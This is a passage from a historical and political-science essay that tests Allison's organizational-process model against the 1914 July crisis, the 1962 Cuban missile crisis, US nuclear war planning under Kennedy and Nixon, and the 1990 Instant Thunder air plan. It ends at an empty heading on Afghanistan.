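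Levy took a middle position in a 1990–91 study of the crisis. Looking back on that study more than a decade later, he wrote that the alliances and the leaders' aims had already made war likely by the time of the assassination. He thought the leaders had some room to manoeuvre, "but not much", and less as the crisis went on. The dates support him. If asked, the Russian staff could easily have produced a workable partial mobilization plan in 1913, but would have found it difficult on 24 July. By noon on 31 July, Russia was fully mobilizing and the German staff was committed to attacking Liège, so any government that waited was risking more than it would have a week earlier.

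Recent work compares the July crisis of 1914 with earlier crises, a comparison that older accounts neglected. In the introduction to a 2014 collection on the outbreak of the war, Levy and Vasquez ask why war came in 1914 and not in one of the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 or 1912–13. German generals had wanted a preventive war for years, and they would have been more confident of winning it earlier. Levy and the historian William Mulligan took up the same question in *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021).

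The crisis of 1912 suggests that mobilization plans did not cause the war by themselves. Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized troops in Galicia that year, and the Russian army was horrified to discover that its intelligence service had missed it. The two armies faced each other through the winter, with the same kinds of railway timetables as in 1914, and both eventually stood down. By 1914 Germany had dropped its plan for an eastern deployment, and Russian officers were determined not to let Austria-Hungary surprise them again, but the larger difference was political. Kokovtsov, who had persuaded the Tsar not to mobilize in 1912, had lost his post, and the ministers who saw the Tsar on 30 July 1914 all favoured mobilization.

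## Did procedures or the president shape the American response in Cuba in 1962?

John F. Kennedy had read Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, and during the Cuban missile crisis he told his brother Robert that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about October 1962. The Soviet Union had begun secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba that summer. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the first sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them on the 16th. He spent a week in secret discussions with a group of advisers called the ExComm. On 22 October he demanded on television that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles, and announced a limited naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. It took effect on the 24th. On the 28th Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles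 from Turkey.

Allison made this crisis the main case for Model II. He worked largely from memoirs, press accounts and interviews because most of the records were still secret. Kennedy had taped many of the ExComm meetings, and Zelikow helped publish the transcripts in the 1990s. In the preface to their 1999 edition, Allison and Zelikow admit that the new evidence shows that a number of the original explanations were incorrect.

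### The missing "surgical" air strike

At first most of the ExComm, including Kennedy, wanted a "surgical" air strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. Allison argued that they could not have one because the Air Force did not study that option during the first week. In his account, the planners started from an existing plan for removing Fidel Castro and produced a bombardment of up to 500 sorties (flights by individual aircraft). Its targets included airfields, storage depots and the guns facing the American base at Guantánamo. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, head of the Tactical Air Command, told Kennedy that he could promise to destroy no more than 90 percent of the missiles. Allison wrote that this "fact was false". The Air Force had assumed that it must bomb widely because the missiles were "mobile", but civilians who checked in the second week found that moving one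 took six days.

Kennedy had begun asking about strikes on Cuba long before the crisis, so a careless estimate does not fully explain his move from an air strike to a blockade. The armed forces had a plan for air attacks alone, Oplan 312, and two for an invasion, Oplans 314 and 316. In late August he ordered the Pentagon to study ways of eliminating any nuclear launch sites in Cuba, including a "pinpoint attack". Sweeney's staff then rewrote the air plan around the kinds of target spy planes were finding. They built a model of the concrete aircraft shelters on Cuban airfields and practised bombing it in Nevada. Kennedy discussed the plans with the Joint Chiefs on 14 September, and a week later he wrote to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, about the aircraft that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might shoot down. Sweeney was moving planes and supplies to Florida at least a week before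 anyone had photographed a ballistic missile in Cuba.

The 90 percent figure also had a better basis than Allison thought. Planners counted the points they had to hit to destroy each target. They knew from practice runs what share of bombs fell within a given distance, and they added aircraft until the chance of destroying the target reached 90 percent. Going much higher would have taken disproportionately more planes. If 20 targets each had an independent 90 percent chance of destruction, the chance of destroying all 20 in one raid would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Even at 99 percent per target, it would be only 82 percent. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was also careful to offer Kennedy 90 percent of the *known* missiles. With the bombs of 1962, no air strike, however large, could have given the president the certainty he wanted from a first raid.

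The Air Force enlarged the planned strike. The smallest version covered the missiles and the suspected warhead stores. The second added Soviet bombers and more than 40 MiG-21 fighters, because the air defences of the southeastern United States could not have stopped them from bombing Miami. The third added scores of anti-aircraft missile sites, because the service did not believe in sending pilots against a target before suppressing its defences. Within a week, the third version grew from 194 sorties to between 350 and 500. Taylor, who had to explain the figures at the White House, told his colleagues, "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen."

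Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that the Air Force was inflating the strike to force him into an invasion. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, complained for years about the military's "trimmings". Allison and Zelikow think ordinary Air Force doctrine explains the strike's size, and they are probably right, since each addition addressed a real danger to pilots or to Florida. Kennedy's senior civilian advisers had also accepted the third version of the strike by 18 October as the smallest that made sense.

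In the second week the smaller strike became possible. Low-flying planes brought back better photographs, and fighters arrived to protect Florida. Civilian experts found that moving a missile would take perhaps 48 hours, not six days as Allison wrote, and that American planes could follow the trucks. On 25 October McNamara told the president that they now had a fair chance of destroying the missiles "with very few aircraft". Kennedy therefore got something close to the option he had wanted, but by then nine days had passed since he first discussed it and three since he announced the blockade.

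By 27 October, Kennedy no longer seemed to want a surgical strike. When a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba that day, he rejected a strike on the one site responsible and said there was no point in trying to "half do it". If the firing continued, he meant to attack all the anti-aircraft sites. This makes it doubtful that he would have ordered a surgical strike on 20 October if the Air Force had offered one.

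Kennedy said on 22 October that he had not given up the idea of a quick strike until the previous morning, when Sweeney briefed him, so the estimate mattered. But he had provisionally chosen the blockade the day before that briefing. He feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate against Berlin, that allies would blame the United States for starting a war, and that the world would compare a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The political scientist Alexander George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, emphasizes that Kennedy thought Khrushchev was rational and would retreat if he had time and a way out, both of which a blockade gave him.

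### How the Navy prepared a limited blockade

The blockade shows what a president can get by asking for a change to an existing plan. After the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs to prepare blockades of Cuba as a possible response to a Soviet blockade of Berlin. Navy planners began a broader plan in the summer of 1962, and on 3 October the Atlantic Fleet issued an order for a total blockade. *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) reconstructs the next steps from Navy records and letters from the officers involved.

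On the morning of 16 October, Taylor mentioned a blockade that would accompany air strikes. That evening McNamara proposed one as a separate option, aimed only at offensive weapons. The Navy started work on the limited version on the 18th, when McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, asked the Joint Chiefs for information about it. McNamara approved the plan on the evening of the 21st, after civilians had removed fuel from the list of banned cargoes. To keep the operation secret, some ships had already left port without their full crews. The blockade began at ten in the morning on the 24th, less than six days after Gilpatric's request.

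A defender of Model II could fairly say that, in ships and training, the limited blockade was a small variation on a plan the Navy already had, since the Navy could hardly have prepared it from nothing in six days. But the president had ordered some of the early planning, and civilians then gave the operation a different purpose. The Joint Chiefs preferred a large air strike and had not recommended a limited blockade. On this option, the evidence favours Krasner, who argued that a president who cares about an issue can compel his departments to produce alternatives.

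A blockade could stop more missiles from reaching Cuba but could not remove those already there, so troops and equipment were moving to the southeastern United States for an invasion. Glaeser (2025) argues in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* that these preparations set the timetable for diplomacy, because bombing could begin about a week after Kennedy's speech and an invasion about a week after that. The plan called for more than 90,000 soldiers. The CIA thought they would face a couple of thousand Soviet troops, but there were about 40,000, with roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that the planners knew almost nothing about.

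Glaeser thinks Kennedy would probably have ordered an invasion if Khrushchev had refused to back down, mainly because American voters expected him to be tough on communists. George, writing in 1971, was less sure that Kennedy would have ordered even an air strike. The secret agreement over the missiles in Turkey, which George could not have known about, supports George's doubt, because it shows that on 27 October Kennedy was still looking for a way out that no military staff had drafted.

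### Why the Americans found the missiles when they did

Allison argued that intelligence routines determined when the United States discovered the missiles. On 12 September an agent in Cuba saw the rear of a large missile on a road. His report had to pass through other agents and took nine days to reach CIA headquarters. It arrived two days after the intelligence chiefs had concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Refugees had also reported missiles, but they had done so since 1959, before any Soviet weapons reached the island. The CIA's file of such reports for that year alone was five inches thick. The 1999 edition keeps most of this explanation, which remains convincing.

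Allison's account of the U-2 flights has held up less well. On 4 October the reconnaissance committee recommended a flight over western Cuba, but the plane did not fly until the 14th. Allison blamed much of the delay on a dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over whose pilots should fly. Allison and Zelikow now say that John McCone, the CIA's director, spent the first five days arguing with other senior officials until Kennedy sided with McCone. Bad weather then kept the plane on the ground. The Air Force did take over the flights, but its pilots had already trained for them.

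The longer gap, from 5 September to 14 October, also resulted largely from a political decision. On 9 September China shot down a U-2 that the United States had lent to Taiwan. American officials remembered the outcry after the Soviet Union shot one down in 1960, and on 10 September they decided to avoid western Cuba, where anti-aircraft missiles were nearly ready. Glaeser says that Kennedy himself had already suspended the flights after those missiles were discovered in late August, though several U-2s flew over or near other parts of Cuba in September. In either case, officials well above the photo analysts chose to reduce surveillance of the part of the island where the Soviet crews were building.

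Kennedy later said that if he had needed to act within the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did". He could take a week because intelligence specialists told him the missiles would not be ready to fire for about ten days. According to Glaeser, the first missiles were already combat-ready when the U-2 photographed them, although fitting their warheads would have taken a few more days. If so, Kennedy had less time than he believed and made a careful decision partly because of a mistaken estimate.

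Soviet routines helped the Americans. A Colonel Wright, studying photographs of anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba, noticed that they formed the same trapezoid he had seen around long-range missile bases in the Soviet Union. By 1 October analysts had recorded their suspicion that long-range missiles were going into the area, and they briefed McNamara that day. A government acting as one careful planner would hardly have used such a recognizable layout in a secret operation. Model II's explanation is that the crews built in Cuba what they had learned to build at home.

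Analysts did less well when they did not recognize a pattern. The National Security Archive (2008), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the analysts failed to identify the bunkers holding the Soviet nuclear warheads, even though they had photographs of the sites.

### Where the Navy stopped Soviet ships

Allison's best-known example of a navy ignoring a president is the position of the blockade line. On the evening of 23 October, the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested to Kennedy that American ships should wait closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Several memoirs reported that Kennedy agreed at once and overruled the Navy's protests. In 1971 Allison concluded that the Navy had not moved the line, and that Kennedy probably had to let one or more Soviet ships through to avoid an early clash. His evidence was that sailors had boarded a freighter,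 the *Marucla*, 180 miles northeast of Nassau on 26 October. From this he calculated that their destroyer must still have been on the Navy's original arc, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba.

The political scientist Dan Caldwell tried to settle the matter in 1978 by checking the positions of eleven ships. Bouchard found that only five of them had stations on the line, and even those often left to refuel or follow Soviet vessels. The Navy's own records are clearer, and show twelve stations on an arc 500 nautical miles from Cuba on 24 October. The line stayed there until the 30th.

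Allison was right about where the American ships were but wrong about why they were there. By 20 October, planners had chosen a distance of 500 miles to keep the ships beyond the reach of aircraft in Cuba. Bouchard thinks that Kennedy asked McNamara to delay the first boardings and perhaps suggested moving the line as a way to do so. McNamara then agreed with Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, to leave the ships in place and board no vessel until it reached the arc. Allison was also wrong that ships had slipped through. The CIA reported on 25 October that no Soviet ship had entered the zone since the blockade began, and that the two ships that had recently arrived in Cuba were already well inside it by then.

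Allison and Zelikow drop the accusation of disobedience and give nearly the opposite account. On 23 October McNamara proposed stopping ships about 800 miles out. After talking to Ormsby-Gore, Kennedy called McNamara and insisted on 500, over McNamara's objection. Bouchard, writing before the transcripts came out, had rejected the 800-mile figure as a slip of memory by Robert Kennedy and others. Both accounts can be true if the ships were stationed at 500 miles and McNamara wanted them to go out to 800 to meet the first Soviet vessels. Sagan (1985), in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, had already suggested something similar. The admiral commanding the blockade had authority to intercept ships beyond the arc, so Kennedy's instruction may simply have kept the operation at the distance originally planned. On this reading the Navy did what the president wanted, and the main objection came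 from his civilian Secretary of Defense.

The 1999 edition adds that this change may have prevented a fight, because under the earlier plan the Navy would have tried to stop the *Kimovsk*, which was carrying missiles, at dawn on 24 October. But *One Minute To Midnight* (Dobbs 2008) uses Soviet and American records to show that the missile ships had received orders to turn back early on the 23rd. By the morning of the 24th, the *Kimovsk* was more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line and heading home. Kennedy did change the plan, but the Navy would have had no missile ship to stop at dawn under either version.

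Nobody in the ExComm knew that the ships had turned back more than a day earlier. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had received reports during the night that ships were turning round, but it considered them inconclusive and did not tell the Navy's command centre until 10:40 a.m. Checking a report before passing it on is normally sensible, but that morning the delay left the president preparing for a confrontation with those ships.

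Once the blockade was in force, Kennedy and his advisers controlled it ship by ship. They let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* continue after it identified itself, and let an East German passenger ship pass. When a Swedish ship under Soviet charter ignored signals to stop, the White House did not allow the Navy to fire. Officers who had rehearsed a different procedure disliked these orders, but the crews followed them.

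### McNamara, Anderson and the submarines

On the evening of 24 October McNamara went to the Navy's command centre to question Anderson. In Allison's early version, McNamara asked who would make the first interception and whether there were Russian speakers on board. Anderson waved a manual of naval regulations at him. McNamara said he did not care what John Paul Jones, a naval hero of the American Revolution, would have done. Anderson told him to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

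The 1999 edition uses a different account, by the intelligence officer Dino Brugioni, in which McNamara and Anderson argued mainly about submarines. McNamara noticed two destroyers far from the line, and Anderson explained that they were holding down a Soviet submarine until it ran short of air and battery power. Astonished, McNamara asked whether this was dangerous. Anderson handed him a black notebook containing the plan, and McNamara pushed it aside. The two accounts agree that the men quarrelled, but either may have the exact words wrong.

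The tape from that morning makes McNamara's astonishment harder to accept. He told Kennedy that he had personally set up a new procedure the day before for bringing submarines to the surface. American ships would signal them to come up by dropping practice depth charges, which could hit a submarine without damaging it. Kennedy worried that the first thing the Americans attacked would be a Soviet submarine, and said, "I'd much rather have a merchant ship." He gave way after McNamara replied that delaying an attack on a submarine that threatened American ships would be extremely dangerous, and that the commander at sea needed freedom to act. McNamara and the president had also approved rules of engagement that allowed ships to use force against submarines in self-defence, in some cases before the other side had fired.

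The Navy had trained for years to track Soviet submarines, so the chase at sea was routine, but the explosive signal was new, and the civilians who ordered it knew too little about its likely effect. The State Department sent the instructions to Moscow, but Dobbs found that nobody passed them on to the submarine crews, who heard explosions around them without knowing what they meant. Kennedy did not know that each of these submarines carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

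On 27 October American ships used the practice charges against the submarine B-59. It had been under water for days, the heat was making men faint, and its batteries were almost empty. Glaeser recounts that, according to the crew, an American plane fired machine guns near the submarine when it surfaced. The exhausted captain ordered a dive and told his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be on board, persuaded him to stop. The story rests mainly on the memories of Soviet sailors, who disagree about some details. Allison could not have used it in 1971, because it became public only decades later.

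Neither procedures alone nor the president's decisions alone explain the incident. Kennedy had asked about the danger, and a civilian who claimed to have studied it in great detail answered him. An improvised procedure and an old one together then helped bring a Soviet captain close to using a nuclear weapon. Bouchard describes a related problem with the blockade as a whole. The White House gave orders directly by telephone and radio but left the usual delegated authority in place, so commanders and civilians could each believe that the same decision was theirs.

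### The nuclear alert

The best evidence that routines could operate outside the president's control comes from the nuclear forces, and most of it was still secret when Allison published his book. The political scientist Scott Sagan later uncovered a series of near-accidents and described them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of whether organizations can manage very dangerous technology without serious accidents. His findings made him pessimistic, especially because officers often had good reasons to keep such incidents quiet.

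On 22 October the Pentagon raised American forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Two days later it raised the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, to DEFCON 2. Allison and Zelikow write that nobody in the White House understood what DEFCON 3 entailed. DEFCON 3 set off thousands of orders, while peacetime work that nobody had thought to cancel continued.

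| Routine | What happened in October 1962 | Why it was dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing bombers | The Strategic Air Command sent nuclear-armed bombers to 40 civilian airports | Some moved within range of the missiles in Cuba, and the move conflicted with McNamara's policy of keeping nuclear war away from cities |
| Arctic bomber flights | The alert put more B-52s on a route where one had strayed nearly 500 miles toward the Soviet border in August | Planners did not correct the route until several days into the alert |
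| Missile tests | On 26 October crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an unarmed missile toward the Pacific | Other missiles at the base now had nuclear warheads, so Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack |
| Radar tests | On 28 October operators accidentally ran a tape of a simulated attack while another radar picked up a satellite | Air defence officers waited for a nuclear explosion in Florida |

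The Vandenberg launch is the clearest example of Allison's idea that an organization will do tomorrow what it was doing yesterday. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's description of an Atlas missile that was ready for a test launch when the alert began. The crews prepared the neighbouring missiles for war and then fired this one on its scheduled date. No one in the White House had weighed the risk that Soviet observers would misread the launch, though there is no sign that they did, or even that they knew about the warheads nearby.

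McNamara did catch one dangerous routine. On 26 October he learned that an intelligence ship, the *Oxford*, was listening to Cuban communications from about 10 miles offshore. He recommended moving it 20 or 30 miles out so that the Cubans could not seize it. The discussion took five minutes. The problem was easy to fix once someone mentioned it, and the same was probably true of the Vandenberg test.

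### Two spy planes on 27 October

Shortly after midnight in Alaska on 27 October, Captain Charles Maultsby took off in a U-2 for the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, a routine mission that had nothing to do with Cuba. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon in Washington he crossed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and two American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to protect him.

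Before the alert, those F-102s would have carried conventional missiles. ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* explains that under DEFCON 3 they carried nuclear ones instead, each powerful enough to destroy everything within half a mile. Only training and orders stopped an individual pilot from firing them. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided back to Alaska and landed safely, and the American and Soviet fighters did not meet.

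The Strategic Air Command could follow much of Maultsby's flight by listening to Soviet air defence radio, but it did not tell McNamara until 1:41 p.m., when Maultsby had already left Soviet airspace. McNamara called Kennedy four minutes later, then learned that a second U-2 had set off on the same kind of mission. He ordered it home and cancelled the rest. Kennedy remarked that there was always somebody "who doesn't get the word", but nobody had ordered these flights to stop. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon adviser, has speculated that Air Force officers deliberately let the flight go ahead to provoke a war. The simpler explanation is that the air-sampling flights had their own schedule and no one connected them with Cuba. Even Maultsby's commander did not know that he had gone to the Pole.

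Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Like Kennedy, he tended to assume that the other side's leader had ordered whatever its forces did. But Khrushchev did not fully control his own forces either. The Soviet officers who had shot down the U-2 over Cuba the day before had orders not to fire without their commander's approval. He was ill and his deputies could not reach him, so they decided for themselves.

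Kennedy handled that second incident very differently because he had considered it in advance. On 23 October he had approved a policy for the loss of a U-2 over Cuba. Under this policy, the military would probably recommend an immediate attack on the site responsible, but only Kennedy, or McNamara if Kennedy was unavailable, could order it. When a U-2 was lost, most of the pressure was to retaliate. Kennedy waited to see how Khrushchev would answer his latest letter, and no American plane attacked. Bouchard calls this one of the most important decisions of the crisis.

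Kennedy could reserve a decision for himself only if someone had told him there was one to make. Krasner could cite the blockade and the Cuban overflights as evidence that Kennedy controlled the forces wherever he paid attention. But Kennedy was giving the crisis nearly all his time and still did not know that fighters in Alaska had nuclear weapons or that a missile test was due in California.

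## What governments did when no prepared plan fitted

Kennedy got a limited blockade of Cuba in six days because the Navy already had a plan for a total one. A year earlier, during a crisis over Berlin, one of his aides looked for a smaller version of the American nuclear war plan and found that the armed forces had none. When no existing plan fits, somebody has to write one during the crisis. In several well-documented American cases, that person worked outside the responsible staff and had a first draft within days or weeks. Finding the forces, the bases and a commander willing to use the draft took much longer.

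### One plan for nuclear war

In 1961 the United States had one plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. Until then the Strategic Air Command and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had each planned their own strikes, often against the same targets. A joint staff in Omaha combined their plans. The staff started from a list of more than 80,000 possible targets, chose 3,729 installations, and worked out that about 1,060 aim points would cover them.

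The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961) is the text of the briefing Kennedy received on the plan. The plan had 14 options, all of which struck military bases and cities together. They differed only in how many hours the forces had to get ready. Option 1 would send 1,004 aircraft and missiles at once, carrying 1,685 weapons. Option 14 would send 2,244, carrying 3,267 weapons, after at least 14 hours of preparation.

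The briefer told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". A president could order the forces to spare eastern Europe, or even to make no direct attacks on cities, but the briefer warned that this carried "grave risks". Later bombers relied on earlier ones to destroy air defences along their route, and aircraft held back might not survive on the ground. Once the president had given the order, nobody could quickly rework the plan for different circumstances.

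In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, or about 108 million people, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). It would also kill about 104 million Chinese, whether or not China had joined the war.

This rigidity began in February 1960, when President Dwight Eisenhower approved the mix of military and urban targets. He acted on a study that had found shortcomings in attacking either kind alone. The Joint Chiefs issued a targeting policy in August, and the Omaha staff finished a plan by 2 December. The National Security Archive reports that Eisenhower later said the result "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The plan took effect in April 1961, after Kennedy had succeeded him.

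### Kaysen's smaller attack

In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev set a December deadline for a Berlin settlement that would have threatened Western access to the city. The American plans for reopening the road to Berlin used ground troops in growing numbers. If Soviet forces defeated those troops, the next prepared plan was SIOP-62, the plan for general nuclear war.

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, had been working at the White House for about a month when he wrote *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memo dated 5 September 1961. In it he asked whether killing half the Soviet population was "an appropriate next step after the repulse of a three-division attack". He thought the president should have a plan for striking first at the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States, while hitting as little else as possible.

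He attached a rough calculation to show that it might be feasible. Soviet bombers had 46 home bases and 26 staging bases from which they could go on to attack America. There were at most eight sites for intercontinental missiles, with two aim points each. That made 88 aim points in all. Attacks on the staging bases could wait an hour, so the first wave had to hit 62. About a third of these, 21, lay close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both within 20 minutes, so 41 bombers would be enough. If a quarter were lost on the way, 55 would have to set out. They would cross the Soviet border separately and at low altitude, and drop all their first bombs within 15 minutes of each other.

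Kaysen estimated that this first raid would kill between 500,000 and a million Soviet citizens. The United States would hold most of its force in reserve and tell Khrushchev that his cities were safe as long as he did not attack American ones.

Kaysen's plan was a sketch by a newcomer. He called his loss rate "quite arbitrary", left the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe to be hit in a later wave or dealt with by threats, and admitted that submarines and dispersed bombers might escape. If the raid failed even slightly and Khrushchev retaliated against cities, a few megatons on New York and Chicago could kill 5 to 13 million Americans. Kaysen defended the plan on the grounds that a president who had just lost a battle in Germany might have to choose between it and SIOP-62.

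Kaysen also noticed a danger in the existing plan. Bombers took about six hours to reach the line where they needed a further order to continue. If the president recalled them after a false alarm, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could leave again. Kaysen feared that the government would be reluctant to believe an alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave it weaker at the worst moment.

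General Maxwell Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser, sent the memo to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the next day. On 19 September Taylor sent him questions reflecting Kennedy's concerns, including whether an attack could leave out cities, China or eastern Europe. Lemnitzer replied on 11 October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence", and that more flexibility would have to wait for forces that could survive a Soviet attack, and for the next year's plan. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, calls this a tacit rejection of Kaysen's proposal and notes that the options in the next plan were also massive.

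The Joint Chiefs wanted a simple plan because a surprise attack would wreck communications, and the surviving crews would need orders they already knew. This was a serious argument for keeping retaliation simple, but Kaysen was asking about an American first strike, which officers would have had time to prepare. The Chiefs' other doubts applied more directly to his idea. They questioned whether Soviet leaders could tell a limited attack from a total one while fallout was drifting over their cities, and they expected some Soviet weapons to survive any attack.

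On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline, so Kennedy never had to decide what to do without a smaller plan. He seems to have been more interested in avoiding nuclear war than in fighting a limited one, and there is little sign that the lack of a smaller plan changed his policy.

### Five years to a presidential directive

Richard Nixon received his briefing on the nuclear plan on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. The plan now had five main options, three for striking first and two for retaliation. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr 2005) gives figures for 1971 showing that each of the smallest options still needed about 3,200 weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called this the "horror strategy" and began asking the Pentagon for something smaller.

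The Joint Chiefs answered that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. A separate Pentagon study found that the command centres could launch a prepared attack but probably would not survive long enough to direct a limited nuclear war. In March 1970 Kissinger flew to Omaha to learn more. The commander reported that "certain aspects" of the plan "were deliberately not gone into". That July Kissinger asked Nixon to order a study, but Nixon showed little enthusiasm.

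Serious work started in early 1972, when Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, set up a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. By mid-year the panel had worked out concepts for a range of smaller attacks. Several departments carried out a review in 1973. That August the director of the Joint Staff estimated that expanding the options would take up to two years, partly because planners did not know which targets mattered most. Kissinger told them to start as though the president had already signed the order. Nixon signed it, as National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), on 17 January 1974, almost five years after his first briefing.

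Even then the planners were slow. In 1975 Kissinger complained that he had been asking for a war plan for years and said, "They can't do it." Some nuclear planners questioned whether civilians should be involved in targeting at all. Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* describes how the new war plan of early 1976 still consisted mainly of large attacks. Small options, using between 2 and 120 weapons, came later.

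Some of the delay fits Krasner's view that departments go their own way when the president is not paying attention. In April 1973, after four years of requests from Kissinger, the president's closest adviser, the head of the Strategic Air Command told a visiting official that designing limited options would require a presidential directive. Kissinger wanted the options badly, but Nixon gave them little of his own time or authority, and by 1974 he was fighting to stay in office.

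Many officials also thought the idea was dangerous. The Joint Chiefs feared that a small strike would provoke a large reply, and a deputy director of the CIA said that once nuclear weapons started landing, "the response is likely to be irrational". A White House committee worried in 1972 that small options might be "more tempting" to use. Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's advisers, argued against relying on them. These officials were debating whether a president should have the option. Their objections are not evidence that the staff was unable to prepare it, although the weak command centres and inaccurate missiles of the time were also practical obstacles.

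When drafts did appear, Kissinger found many of the limited strikes "too timid", according to a 1974 memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*. He thought a very mild attack might convince the enemy to carry on. The planners could fairly have replied that nobody had told them how small a nuclear attack should be or what it should achieve. A later memo, published by the National Security Archive, shows that the forces eventually had approved limited options they could carry out, but the government had still not done everything NSDM-242 required.

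### An air campaign in nine days

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, US Central Command had a draft plan for defending Saudi Arabia but nothing ready for attacking Iraq itself. It had rehearsed the draft in an exercise weeks before. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Strategy of Desert Storm*, aircraft in that exercise were to slow the invaders until American ground forces arrived, and air strikes across the border came last. The command had expected weeks of warning, which it did not get.

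Schwarzkopf, who led the command, feared that Saddam Hussein would use chemical weapons or push on into Saudi Arabia while few American troops were there to stop him. On the morning of 8 August he telephoned the Air Force staff at the Pentagon. The chief of staff was away giving a speech, so his deputy, General Mike Loh, took the call. In Reynolds's reconstruction in *Heart of the Storm*, Schwarzkopf said he was thinking of an air campaign but had nobody who could plan one, and Loh promised a plan in about a week.

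The headquarters staff had no formal role in writing war plans. Its job was to organize, train and equip the Air Force. But Loh knew that Colonel John Warden, who ran an office of strategists in the basement, had started on an air campaign two days earlier without being asked. Warden had expected trouble interesting anybody in it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instant Thunder and the Roots of Desert Storm* (2026) describes resistance from other parts of the Air Force, where generals thought the work belonged to Schwarzkopf's air commander, Lieutenant General Charles Horner.

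Warden briefed Schwarzkopf in Florida on 10 August and returned on the 17th with a plan of about 200 pages. He called it Instant Thunder, to distinguish it from Rolling Thunder, the gradual bombing of North Vietnam. It listed 84 targets, including air defences, power stations, oil refineries, telephone exchanges and government headquarters. American aircraft would hit them over six to nine days, cutting Saddam off from his army and his people. Warden expected Iraq to leave Kuwait without much fighting.

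Warden could work so fast because much of the material already existed. He had published a book on air campaigns, and his staff had spent the previous year debating how to attack a country's leadership first. The Defense Intelligence Agency had a computer list of known targets in Iraq, and the archives held photographs. During the same week Central Command drew up its own list of 109 targets, which included 76 of Warden's 84. The new idea was to attack these targets in a short, separate campaign at the start of a war.

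The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official study of the air war, says that Warden was offering Schwarzkopf and Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the only offensive option they would have for months. It also lists what he missed. He left the Iraqi army alone, apart from air defences and chemical weapons. His planners did not know about Iraq's most important new nuclear site, and they omitted a biological weapons centre that had been on Central Command's own list in July. They had no solution to the mobile Scud launchers, which caused so much trouble in the war.

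Schwarzkopf and Powell liked Warden's plan but wanted it to do more against the Iraqi army. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schwarzkopf asked on 10 August what it would take to weaken Iraq's deployed forces by half before a ground offensive, and Powell said the next day that he wanted the Iraqi army destroyed. Horner was more hostile. When Warden briefed him in Riyadh on 20 August, Horner asked what would happen if the bombing provoked Iraq to invade Saudi Arabia. Warden thought attack aircraft and helicopters could stop the tanks, but Horner, who would have been responsible for stopping them, did not want to depend on that. He sent Warden home but kept three of his officers, who helped turn the draft into a larger plan with 238 targets by December. It supported a four-phase theatre plan that included wearing down the Iraqi army in Kuwait and then attacking it on the ground.

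The bombing began on 17 January 1991, and Iraq still held Kuwait when coalition troops attacked 38 days later, on 24 February. This makes it doubtful that Instant Thunder would have driven the Iraqis out in nine days, especially since Warden meant to leave their army untouched. If George H. W. Bush had ordered it in late August 1990, he might have damaged Baghdad badly and still faced an Iraqi army in Kuwait, with few allied ground forces in its way. The plan was much better suited to hitting back if Saddam attacked first, which is what Schwarzkopf had asked for.

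Instant Thunder nevertheless does not fit Model II easily. A commander asked for a plan his staff did not have, and officers elsewhere wrote it before any decision was due. Allison could answer, correctly, that the plan only rearranged existing routines, since the pilots would have flown familiar aircraft with familiar bombs. But then the limit that routines impose is much looser than "the range of buttons" suggests.

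### Afghanistan in 26 days

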